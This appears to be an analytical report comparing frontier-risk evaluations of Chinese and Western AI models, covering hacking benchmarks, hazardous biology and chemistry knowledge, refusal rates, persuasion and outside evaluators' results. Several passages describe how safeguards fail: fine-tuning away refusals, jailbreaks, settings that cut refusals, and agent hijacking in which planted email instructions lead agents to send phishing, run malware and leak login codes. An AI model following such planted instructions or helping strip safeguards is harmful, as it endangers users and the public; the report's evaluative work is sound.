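The averages use a scale that runs from the weakest to the strongest result in the sample, so adding one much better model would lower the other models' averages even if their own results stayed the same. Averages from different editions would therefore not be comparable. Readers also cannot build similar pairs from the 2026 report alone, because it has no section on general ability.

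### Signs that the tests missed some ability

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget and further training. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker and, in a capability test, also safer. A common check is to compare the evaluator's scores with the developer's published scores. Shanghai AI Lab doesn't make this comparison for general ability, but its table contains some odd results.

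DeepSeek V3-0324 and R1-0528 both score 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, although R1 is a reasoning model and scores far higher on AIME 2024, at 86.7% to V3's 53.3%. The tie is surprising because, in the same table, turning on reasoning raises Qwen-3-32B's GPQA score from 53.5% to 68.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 67.7% to 75.8%. It could be a copying error, or the test settings may have held R1 back. Until someone repeats the test, R1's GPQA score is a poor guide to its knowledge of science.

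The agent tests look even less reliable. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen-3-8B scores 34.5% with reasoning on, while the much larger Qwen-3-32B scores 17.3%. Yet the 32B model scores higher on LiveCodeBench, an ordinary programming test. The larger model probably worked badly with the agent software, for example by formatting its commands incorrectly or running out of messages. Similar problems could lower a model's score on a hacking test, where a lower score counts as safer.

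The 30-message limit in CyBench may also have lowered scores. Some agents, including ones built on DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini, ran out of messages before finishing. Shanghai AI Lab interprets these failures as a sign that the challenges were too hard for the models. That may be right, but the lab would need longer runs to tell whether a model was stuck or still making progress. Allowing extra submissions would probably help less, because 83 of the 90 successful runs were right on the first submission.

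The laboratory describes its biology testing as "low-elicitation" and suggests that, with more effort to draw out their abilities, models might already be past its yellow line for troubleshooting laboratory procedures. It also tested the models without tools on four question sets designed for models with tools, which cover tasks such as searching databases and interpreting gene sequences.

Weak elicitation affects Western models too, so it doesn't show that the laboratory tested Chinese ones more leniently. A high score on a dangerous task is strong evidence that a model can do it, while a low score is only weak evidence that it can't. DeepSeek-R1-0528's 25% on CyBench, for instance, is better read as a minimum estimate of its ability.

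### Models with their safeguards left on

In the 2025 experiments on hacking, biology, chemistry and persuasion, the staff tested models as their developers had released them, without fine-tuning any to remove safeguards. The 2026 overview of experiments doesn't list a test with such fine-tuning either. In the closest experiment, on emergent misalignment, training data that was only 1–5% flawed was enough to cause dishonesty in other areas. That result is useful for a company worried about contaminated training data, but it doesn't measure how much a model with its safeguards removed could help an attacker.

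The omission matters most where refusals count towards the safety score. For hazardous biological knowledge, Shanghai AI Lab averages four numbers: the model's error rates on two tests of knowledge and its refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. The yellow line is at 0.55, and a lower score is worse. Llama-3.1-8B's error rates were 28.4% and 52.0%, and its refusal rates were 100% and 74.0%. That gives

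(0.284 + 0.520 + 1.000 + 0.740) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.64,

which is on the safe side of the line. Now suppose an attacker trains away the refusals and leaves the knowledge intact. The refusal rates fall to zero, and the score becomes

(0.284 + 0.520 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.20,

far on the wrong side. Real fine-tuning might leave some refusals in place or damage some of the knowledge, so 0.20 is an illustration, not a forecast. Still, this model passes because it refuses, and an attacker with the weights can work on exactly that.

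Chinese models have the same weakness. DeepSeek-R1-0528 refused 84.5% of the openly harmful biology questions but correctly answered 86.3% of the questions on hazardous biological knowledge. Users of DeepSeek's own service would often encounter these refusals, but a modified copy might provide the knowledge without refusing.

According to Tse and colleagues, ordinary input-output tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, so they ask evaluators to test fine-tuned versions too. In research they cite, the safety-trained model could be prompted to write harmful training examples, so an attacker doesn't have to collect them. In other work they cite, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

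Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and one without them grows with model size. They accept that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes more computing power and expertise than most people have, so this may matter less for those models. But a capable group would have the most to gain from modifying them, and it could then share the result.

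Removing safeguards would probably have a smaller effect on hacking results. CyBench's instructions describe the agent as a security professional in a competition, so the model has little reason to refuse. Better tools and longer runs would do more to reveal its limits than removing safeguards.

The laboratory could have run the missing test on most of the 2025 models. It already had the Qwen models, up to 72B, running on its own machines, with access to their weights. The staff could have fine-tuned one of the smaller ones on a modest set of harmful examples, repeated the biology and chemistry questions, and published both sets of scores. They would have needed more hardware to do this for DeepSeek, because outsiders can't change a model's weights through a vendor's interface.

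## Test results on misuse: cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, persuasion

In Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 tests, the Chinese models were weaker than the best Western ones at autonomous hacking, showed about as much knowledge of hazardous biology, and refused fewer dangerous questions in most comparisons. The persuasion ranking depended on whether the target was a person or another AI model.

### Hacking in the 2025 report

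The table shows each model's success score as a percentage. Each model had one run at the 40 CyBench challenges and up to five at the 15 PACEbench scenarios. A higher score means a more capable attacker, but every model stayed in the green zone.

| Model | CyBench | PACEbench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.0 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 10.0 | 0.0 |
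| Qwen-2.5-72B | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.5 | 41.7 |
| o4-mini | 22.5 | 38.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 22.5 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.5 | 16.7 |

R1 came first on CyBench with ten challenges solved, but o4-mini and both Claude models solved nine, and a second run could easily have changed the order. On PACEbench the gap was much wider, and all five proprietary models beat every open-weight one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the closest match to R1 in general ability, scored twice as high as R1. R1 had done better than Gemini on general assistant tasks, so weak tool use doesn't obviously explain its lower score. R1 may have worked badly with the agent software.

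Shanghai AI Lab measured the difficulty of each CyBench challenge by how long the first human team took to solve it. Nearly all the challenges that models solved had taken people less than 11 minutes. R1 and o4-mini each solved one that had taken 42 minutes, and Qwen-3-32B solved one that had taken 132 minutes. That last result is striking for a model small enough to run on modest hardware, though one success in one run could be luck. The agents also had unrestricted internet access, and competitors often publish solutions to old challenges. The lab doesn't mention checking whether any agent had looked up a solution.

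PACEbench includes nine scenarios with a single known vulnerability, which between 28% and 86% of human practitioners had solved. In these, the stronger models reliably exploited some types of flaw but almost never managed others. When secure machines were added to the network, many agents wasted effort on them. Some agents found the one vulnerable machine among several, but none completed either of the other two network scenarios. In the full chain, Qwen-3-32B, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke into the first machine but got no further. A few models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got past a badly configured firewall, but none got past a well-configured one.

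Shanghai AI Lab ran each single-vulnerability scenario in two versions, one with a general description of the flaw and one with a detailed write-up of the solution, but doesn't say which version counts towards the score. A model that succeeds only by following a write-up hasn't shown the autonomy that PACEbench is supposed to measure, so the 30% of the score that comes from these scenarios is hard to interpret.

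### Harder scenarios and an automated defence

The 2026 report has no new CyBench scores, so the laboratory hasn't shown whether newer models cross its line for helping a human attacker. It ran ten of its 13 models, all but Hunyuan-A13B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, on the larger version of PACEbench, which has 17 single vulnerabilities, seven networks with several machines, five chained attacks and three firewalls. Single vulnerabilities and firewalls each count for 20% of the total, and networks and chains for 30% each. The agents again had five attempts at each scenario, with at most 80 steps for a single vulnerability and 150 for anything else.

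| Model | Single | Networks | Chains | Firewalls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.0 | 37.0 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 37.0 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 35.0 | 26.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.0 | 21.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 15.3 |
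| Seed-OSS-36B | 29.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | 24.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Grok 4 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still lead, but the gap between Western and Chinese models is less consistent than in 2025. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-4.7 scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 exploited only one of the 17 single vulnerabilities. Such a low result for a leading company's model suggests that it refused the tasks or couldn't work with the agent software.

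Shanghai AI Lab writes that no model got past any of the three firewalls, but its table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 each getting past one. If the text is right, GPT-5.2's total falls to about 21%, close to Qwen3-Max's, and MiniMax-M2.1's to about 9%. If the table is right, an open-weight Chinese model got past an up-to-date commercial-grade firewall, which is a more serious finding than any in the accompanying discussion. The laboratory should publish the logs of those three runs to settle the discrepancy.

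The published chain scores do not match the stated scoring rule. Under that rule, each scenario counts as a complete success or a failure, so a model's score on five chains could only be a multiple of 20%. The published scores include 6.7% and 13.3%, which are one fifteenth and two fifteenths. The staff probably gave credit for each stage or machine, which would fit their statement that no model completed a full attack. They name Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as examples of models that got through the first stage, but in the table Qwen3-Max did as well as Claude, and GLM-4.7 and Doubao did as well as Gemini.

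Claude Sonnet 4.5's total corresponds to a safety score of about 0.67, above the 2025 yellow line of 0.5, but that line doesn't apply to the harder mix of scenarios. Because the scenarios are harder, the drop from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 41.7% doesn't mean that Anthropic's models have become worse at hacking.

The laboratory's countermeasure, called RvB (red team versus blue team), uses models to repair software. An attacking agent looks for a weakness and records the affected file, the cause and an attack that worked. A defending agent built on the same model reads this record and the source code, writes a patch, and checks that the software still runs. The defending agent can retry up to three times before the attacker tries again. The laboratory tested RvB with GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max and two Gemini models.

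A repair counts only if it stops the attack and leaves the software working. RvB initially did worse than a comparison system in which agents cooperated, but overtook it by the third round. RvB's repairs succeeded 80% of the time in that round and 90% by the fifth. RvB never broke the software, while the comparison system did so in as many as 60% of cases. RvB also used over 18% fewer tokens. It is promising for a company fixing its own code, but less useful against an unknown attacker, because the attacker won't provide a record of the flaw. It also doesn't make any model less dangerous, because a criminal can run the attacking agent without making the repairs.

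### Laboratory skills in biology

In biology, the 2025 report tests whether a model can help with practical laboratory work, and whether it has hazardous knowledge and will share it. The first experiment relies mainly on two question sets. BioLP-Bench has 800 cases that test error-finding, and another model grades the answers. In ProtocolQA, the model chooses among possible fixes for a procedure that has gone wrong.

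R1 had the best score of any model on ProtocolQA, where models choose answers from a list. It scored 76.9%, just below the experts' 79.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 63.9%, Qwen-3-32B 63.0% and DeepSeek-V3-0324 48.1%. On BioLP-Bench, models have to find the problem themselves, which is closer to what someone with a failed experiment would need. Both o4-mini and Sonnet 4 beat the experts on this test, but R1 was far below expert level at 20.9%. Qwen-3-32B scored 18.9% and V3 11.4%.

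The laboratory set its yellow line by averaging the experts' error rates on the two sets:

((1 − 0.384) + (1 − 0.790)) ÷ 2 = 0.413.

The same calculation gives 0.45 for o4-mini, 0.46 for Sonnet 4, 0.51 for R1 and 0.59 for Qwen-3-32B. No model fell below the line, and Shanghai AI Lab marked this experiment green in its overview. Because the elicitation was weak, o4-mini's margin of 0.04 offers little reassurance, and R1's larger margin isn't conclusive either.

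### Hazardous knowledge and the willingness to share it

The biology knowledge score combines 1,273 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Biology with 510 tasks about whether a protein is toxic. The staff measured refusals with 297 openly dangerous questions and 600 subtler requests from SOSBench, a set built around official hazard classifications. The comparison below gives percentages for the pairs of models most closely matched in general ability.

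| Model | WMDP-Biology correct | Openly dangerous biology refused | Subtler biology refused | Subtler chemistry refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 81.3 | 59.6 | 33.2 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.6 | 92.9 | 58.9 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 84.4 | 54.9 | 12.8 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 83.0 | 93.6 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 50.4 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2 | 42.1 | 64.6 | 75.4 |

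The models in each pair have almost the same knowledge and differ almost entirely in how often they refuse. Llama and Claude refused more than their Chinese counterparts in every column. R1 refused twice as many openly dangerous questions as Gemini but fewer of the subtler ones. Weak refusals also occur outside China. France's Mistral-Small-3.1 refused only 18.0% of the subtler biology requests. It is also an open-weight model, but so are several Llama models that refused much more often.

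Turning on reasoning had no consistent effect on refusals. It cut Qwen-3-32B's refusals of openly dangerous biology questions from 79.1% to 35.7%, but raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusals of the subtler requests from 67.9% to 95.6%. A user could therefore make Qwen-3-32B refuse far fewer openly dangerous questions by changing a setting, without retraining the model.

The laboratory's safety formula averages error and refusal rates. Applied to all the published results, it puts 16 of the 18 models below the biology line. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.57, pass. With reasoning turned on where possible, the Chinese models score from 0.21 for Qwen-3-32B to 0.40 for R1.

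The formula breaks down for open weights. Once an attacker has trained the refusals away, even a model that got every knowledge question wrong would score

(1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.50,

still on the wrong side of the line. The score would put an ignorant model and an expert one in the same zone. For open-weight models, readers should set the refusals aside and compare knowledge directly. DeepSeek's V4-Pro suggests that this concern is still current: when Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked its safeguards, they found them brittle.

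The WMDP knowledge test is too easy to separate dangerous models from the rest. All 18 models beat the expert score of 60.5%, which comes from only two people working without outside resources. Even Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the weakest models in general ability, got 73.5%. Shanghai AI Lab also cites studies in which a range of models gave people no significant help beyond what they could get from the internet, even though GPT-4 had answered 60–75% of the WMDP questions correctly. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model could help someone make a weapon.

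### Chemistry, and why the yellow zone stayed open

The chemistry experiment follows the same plan, with 408 questions on hazardous knowledge, two sets on toxicity and safety, and two sets of harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on hazardous knowledge, at 79.4%, followed by R1 at 78.9% and V3 at 77.2%. Two experts had averaged 43.3%. Most models refused very few of the 454 requests that one set's developers considered openly harmful. Qwen-2.5-72B refused 1.3%, V3 3.3%, Gemini 4.2%, R1 18.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 21.8%.

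Refusal rates are much higher on SOSBench, where Sonnet 4 refused 83.2% of the chemistry requests. Either developers have neglected chemistry or many of the 454 questions in the first set resemble ordinary chemistry questions. The laboratory concludes that safeguards are weaker in chemistry than in biology. That seems plausible, but chemists should check how dangerous the 454 questions are before anyone treats a 1% refusal rate as a near-total failure.

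By the laboratory's own formula, 17 of the 18 models score below the chemistry threshold of 0.513. Only Llama-3.1-8B passes, though o4-mini misses by less than 0.01. The eight Chinese models score between 0.33 and 0.41.

The laboratory's official verdict, that it was "unable to rule out" the yellow zone for most models, is therefore milder than its hazardous-knowledge scores warrant. It had reasons to be cautious about both a harsher and a milder verdict. The expert baselines are thin, and staff set parts of the thresholds, such as the 80% target for refusals, by judgement. But weak elicitation may have hidden some ability, and staff lacked access to more sensitive private question sets, including a virology test. The simplest reading of the scores would have been to call most models yellow and warn that the threshold was provisional.

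No later edition appears to have addressed the question, although Shanghai AI Lab itself warned in 2025 that threshold assessments might be obsolete within months.

### Persuading people

The laboratory recruited 8,913 participants for the persuasion experiment. Each discussed three of nine topics, such as nuclear power or AI in schools, with a model that presented itself as a helpful assistant. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after a conversation of more than five turns. The model's task was to raise ratings that began at 5 or below and lower all others.

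Any movement in the intended direction appears to have counted as a success, so a person who went from 3 to 4 would count as persuaded despite still disagreeing. The yellow line was a success rate of 60%. The staff then repeated the opinion test on the same topics with another model, o4-mini, as the target. In a further experiment, the tested model tried to steer o4-mini's yes-or-no vote on public policy in a randomly chosen direction. All figures are success rates in per cent.

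| Persuading model | People | o4-mini's opinion | o4-mini's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 63.1 | 93.7 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 58.3 | 88.5 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 57.4 | 85.6 | 89.2 |
| o4-mini | 54.3 | 54.7 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1 | 87.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 47.2 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 47.2 | 66.4 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5 | 89.5 | 75.3 |
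| Qwen-2.5-72B | 41.1 | 49.1 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | no result | 80.4 | 88.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model that crossed the yellow-zone threshold in the experiment with people. Most of the others crossed it by persuading o4-mini, yet in the summary of the 2025 report, Shanghai AI Lab attributes most models' yellow-zone ratings to "their effective influence on humans". Based on the human experiment alone, both Chinese models in it would have been green, with R1 close to the threshold and Qwen-2.5-72B far from it.

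The human results are still the most useful evidence here. If staff divided the conversations evenly among ten models, each had roughly 2,700, so chance is unlikely to explain the large gap between R1 and Qwen. The main weakness is that the laboratory describes no comparison group that had a neutral conversation, and some people change a rating whenever they think about a subject for a few minutes. In about 28% of Qwen-2.5-72B's conversations, opinions moved in the opposite direction to the one intended, a sign of how much they shifted for reasons other than successful persuasion. The experiment also didn't test whether the changes lasted.

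The published size of the shifts is less reliable than the success rates. The averages run from 1.83 points for Qwen-2.5-72B to 2.36 for R1 and Sonnet 4. Only 41% of Qwen's conversations moved people as intended, so an average gain of 1.83 across all of them would require a much wider spread of results than the table shows. The figure probably leaves out some conversations or ignores the direction of movement, so it shouldn't be read as the effect on a typical participant.

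### Persuading other models

Models are poor substitutes for human participants in persuasion tests. In the opinion tests, GPT-4o was the second least persuasive model with people but the second most persuasive with o4-mini. On average, models persuaded o4-mini in 76% of these tests and people in 51%. The laboratory acknowledges that models are easier to persuade but hopes that a correction could eventually make them useful as simulated participants. GPT-4o's change in rank suggests that simply adjusting for the higher success rates wouldn't be enough.

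The voting test also sets a low threshold for extra safeguards, a success rate of 60%. Staff chose the desired side at random, so a voter that never changed its mind would end up on that side about half the time, and the laboratory uses this 50% as its baseline. A model can therefore reach 60% by changing only about one in five opposing votes. Fifteen of the 18 models passed 60%. Chinese reasoning models were especially successful, with 97.2% for QwQ-32B and 96.3% for Qwen-3-32B. These results matter for anyone who lets AI agents negotiate with or advise one another, but they are weak evidence about election campaigns aimed at people.

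In the 2026 report, Shanghai AI Lab repeated both model-to-model tests on ten newer models and summarised the old human experiment without running a new one.

| Persuading model | Voter model's opinion | Voter model's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 92.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.1 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 95.5 | 87.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 95.3 | 68.0 |
| Grok 4 | 92.2 | 79.2 |
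| Seed-OSS-36B | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | 89.0 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.6 | 65.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 82.2 | 94.4 |

All ten models exceed 60% on both tests. The average for opinions rose from 76% in 2025 to 92%, with little difference between the Chinese models (about 92%) and the Western ones (about 93%). The voter was presumably o4-mini again, which would make the comparison between years fairer than the one for hacking. But the scores are now so close to the maximum that the test can barely distinguish the models, and a voter that is harder to sway would improve it. The laboratory attributes the rise to stronger reasoning models. That can't fully explain it, since GPT-5.2 and Doubao are both reasoning models and have the two lowest scores for opinions.

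To train models to resist persuasion, the laboratory collected 9,566 records of human behaviour and used GPT-4o to add reasoning and personality descriptions. It trained two Qwen-2.5 models on this material, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for holding their position against a persuader. The 32B model's average opinion shift across eight persuaders fell from 3.29 to 1.68 points.

For the 7B model, Shanghai AI Lab reports that the average fell from 3.56 to 1.34, which gives its headline reduction of 62.36%. The eight individual results average 3.33 before training, so the correct reduction is about 60%, which is still large. The training protects AI agents from being talked out of their instructions, but it doesn't protect people, because it leaves the persuading models unchanged. The laboratory doesn't report whether the trained models would still change their positions when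 the other side was right, and rewarding them for holding firm could easily make them resist correct arguments too.

### Whether newer models are less safe

Comparing an older and a newer model from the same developer is a fair way to check Shanghai AI Lab's remark about declining safety scores. The table gives success rates in per cent, so an increase means a lower safety score.

| Older and newer model | CyBench | PACEbench | o4-mini's vote |
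|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B → Qwen-3-32B, reasoning off | 2.5 → 5.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 70.4 → 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 → R1-0528 | 10.0 → 25.0 | 6.7 → 13.3 | 88.9 → 89.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B → Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 → 7.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 64.2 → 63.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 20.0 → 22.5 | 41.7 → 31.7 | 78.8 → 80.2 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 17.5 → 22.5 | 16.7 → 38.3 | 75.3 → 63.5 |

On CyBench, newer models from both Chinese and Western developers solved more challenges than older ones, although Claude and Qwen each improved by just one. On PACEbench, newer models from DeepSeek and OpenAI did better at hacking, while Claude's did worse. In the voting test, only Qwen became much more persuasive, and OpenAI's newer model was less persuasive than its older one.

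In the tests with people, the only two comparisons available are between Western models, and both support the remark. Claude's success rate rose from 58.3% to 63.1%, and OpenAI's from 43.5% to 54.3%. The laboratory published no human results for two models from the same Chinese developer, so it hasn't shown that Chinese models are becoming more persuasive to people.

Reasoning probably explains much of the rise in hacking ability. Qwen-3-32B solved two CyBench challenges with reasoning off and seven with it on, while its Qwen-2.5 predecessor solved one. QwQ-32B, the reasoning version of that predecessor, solved four. An open-weight model's release date is therefore a poor guide to its hacking risk. Whoever deploys one should test it with reasoning on, since an attacker would use it that way.

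## What other evaluators found in the same Chinese models

The most direct way to check a test result is to have someone else run the same model on the same benchmark. This is possible for DeepSeek-R1-0528, which a US government body tested within months of Shanghai AI Lab. Their results differ partly because one evaluator elicited more of the model's capabilities and partly because the two asked different questions. For the Chinese models in the 2026 report, the closest outside evidence comes from tests of their successors and rivals.

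### DeepSeek-R1-0528, tested twice

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it published results for three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. Of the seven models, only R1-0528 is also in the 2025 report.

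CAISI ran the weights locally, according to TechRepublic, so its results for R1-0528, unlike the laboratory's, can't reflect a vendor's filter.

Three benchmarks appear in both sets of results. CAISI listed its R1-0528 scores again in its late 2025 evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Shanghai AI Lab | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| CyBench (hacking challenges) | 25.0 | 35.5 |
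| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 69.7 | 81.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 83.6 | 89.0 |

CAISI got the higher score each time. Its GPQA result suggests that the laboratory's figure, which put R1-0528 level with the non-reasoning V3, was too low. The CyBench gap is less certain, because a single run of 40 challenges can easily be several points off by chance. Still, all three differences suggest that the laboratory's elicitation was weak.

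The difference doesn't change the model's zone. CAISI's figure gives a safety score of 1 − 0.355 = 0.645, which is still above the laboratory's yellow line of 0.60, but the margin shrinks from 0.15 to 0.045.

The same calculation works for the other models in CAISI's table. CVE-Bench, the second hacking benchmark, tests whether an agent can exploit known software vulnerabilities.

| Model | CyBench, % solved | CVE-Bench, % solved | Safety score on CyBench |
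|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.5 | 65.6 | 0.265 |
| gpt-oss | 49.5 | 42.2 | 0.505 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 46.9 | 66.7 | 0.531 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0 | 50.5 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 0.645 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 0.833 |

The three models below 0.60 are all American, and one of them, gpt-oss, has open weights. Two Chinese models are exactly on that line. The laboratory set the line using its own agent and a limit of 30 messages, so it might have chosen a different figure with CAISI's setup. Even so, its finding that no model had crossed the line in 2025 depended partly on which models it tested, such as Sonnet 4 instead of Opus 4.

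CAISI and the laboratory broadly agree that R1-0528 is worse at hacking than the leading Western models. In CAISI's tests, it solved a little over half as many CVE-Bench tasks as GPT-5 or Opus 4. On the laboratory's own benchmark of autonomous attacks, it scored less than half as much as the leading Western models. CAISI's results also support the laboratory's remark that newer models are better at hacking, since R1-0528 solved more than twice as many CyBench challenges as the original R1.

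### Refusals with and without a jailbreak

The refusal results for R1-0528 seem to conflict at first. The model refused 84.5% of openly dangerous biology questions in Shanghai AI Laboratory's test, but it responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests in CAISI's test, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompting technique meant to get past a model's refusals, whereas the laboratory asked its questions directly. The subjects also differed, since TechRepublic mentions phishing and malware. Both results can therefore be right, because they measure responses to different kinds of requests. Copying a jailbreak from the internet takes far less skill than retraining the model.

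CAISI's figure is the more useful of the two for assessing misuse, but it is less useful for comparing countries because the American models CAISI tested all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the laboratory's tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only half as many openly dangerous biology questions as R1-0528 did. A jailbreak test that included Google's and Meta's models might have produced a smaller gap.

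CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The absolute rates that TechRepublic gives for the older R1 are also high. It tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

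Hijacking isn't one of the laboratory's seven risk areas, so a company could read the 2025 report without learning about this weakness. The weakness may matter more than anything the laboratory measured to a business that wants an agent to handle its email. CAISI also scores how often models repeat Chinese government narratives, which also falls outside the laboratory's definition of frontier risk.

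In July 2025, CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, released evaluations of 15 models, including two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT identified high risks but anonymised most of the results, so readers cannot compare them with the laboratory's findings model by model.

### How far newer Chinese models trail in hacking

Outside evaluators have mostly tested newer Chinese models than the ones in the laboratory's 2026 report, such as GLM-5.2 rather than GLM-4.7 and Kimi K3 rather than Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. They also tested DeepSeek's V4 models, which fill the largest gap in the laboratory's sample.

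The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The institute also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. Attacking the network takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The institute then looked for older proprietary models that had done equally well.

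| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Simulated network | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the lag for V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a model that was already seven months old and had never led the field in hacking.

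The laboratory's 2026 results were similar. GLM-4.7 exploited as many single vulnerabilities as GPT-5.2 but fell behind on tasks involving several machines. In both cases, a Chinese open-weight model came closest to the leading Western models on short, self-contained problems.

AISI's results also show a weakness in the laboratory's sample. Sonnet 4.5, which AISI places below the frontier in hacking, was the best at hacking of the ten models the laboratory tested. Anthropic had released the stronger Opus 4.5 in November 2025, two months before the laboratory finished testing. The laboratory's comparison therefore probably made Chinese models look closer to the best Western ones than they were.

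The laboratory's hacking scores don't account for cost. AISI estimates that a full-length run on the simulated network costs about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could try V4-Pro about 70 times. Repeated attempts help if the model fails at random, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

CAISI had tested V4 Pro two months earlier and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. This doesn't contradict AISI's shorter lag on hacking tasks, because CAISI's estimate also covers software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI gives each model an ability level θ and each task a difficulty level δ, and assumes that

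probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It fits these levels to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converts them to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. If V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

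Measuring the lag on a single scale makes it easy to state but can hide uneven abilities. CAISI's hacking result for V4 Pro comes from one benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, and CAISI estimated the model's 32% score from only part of the question set. AISI's 70 tasks are better evidence of V4 Pro's hacking ability.

### A complete attack by a Chinese model

No model in either of the laboratory's reports completed a full attack chain. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has since completed one in a British and American test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

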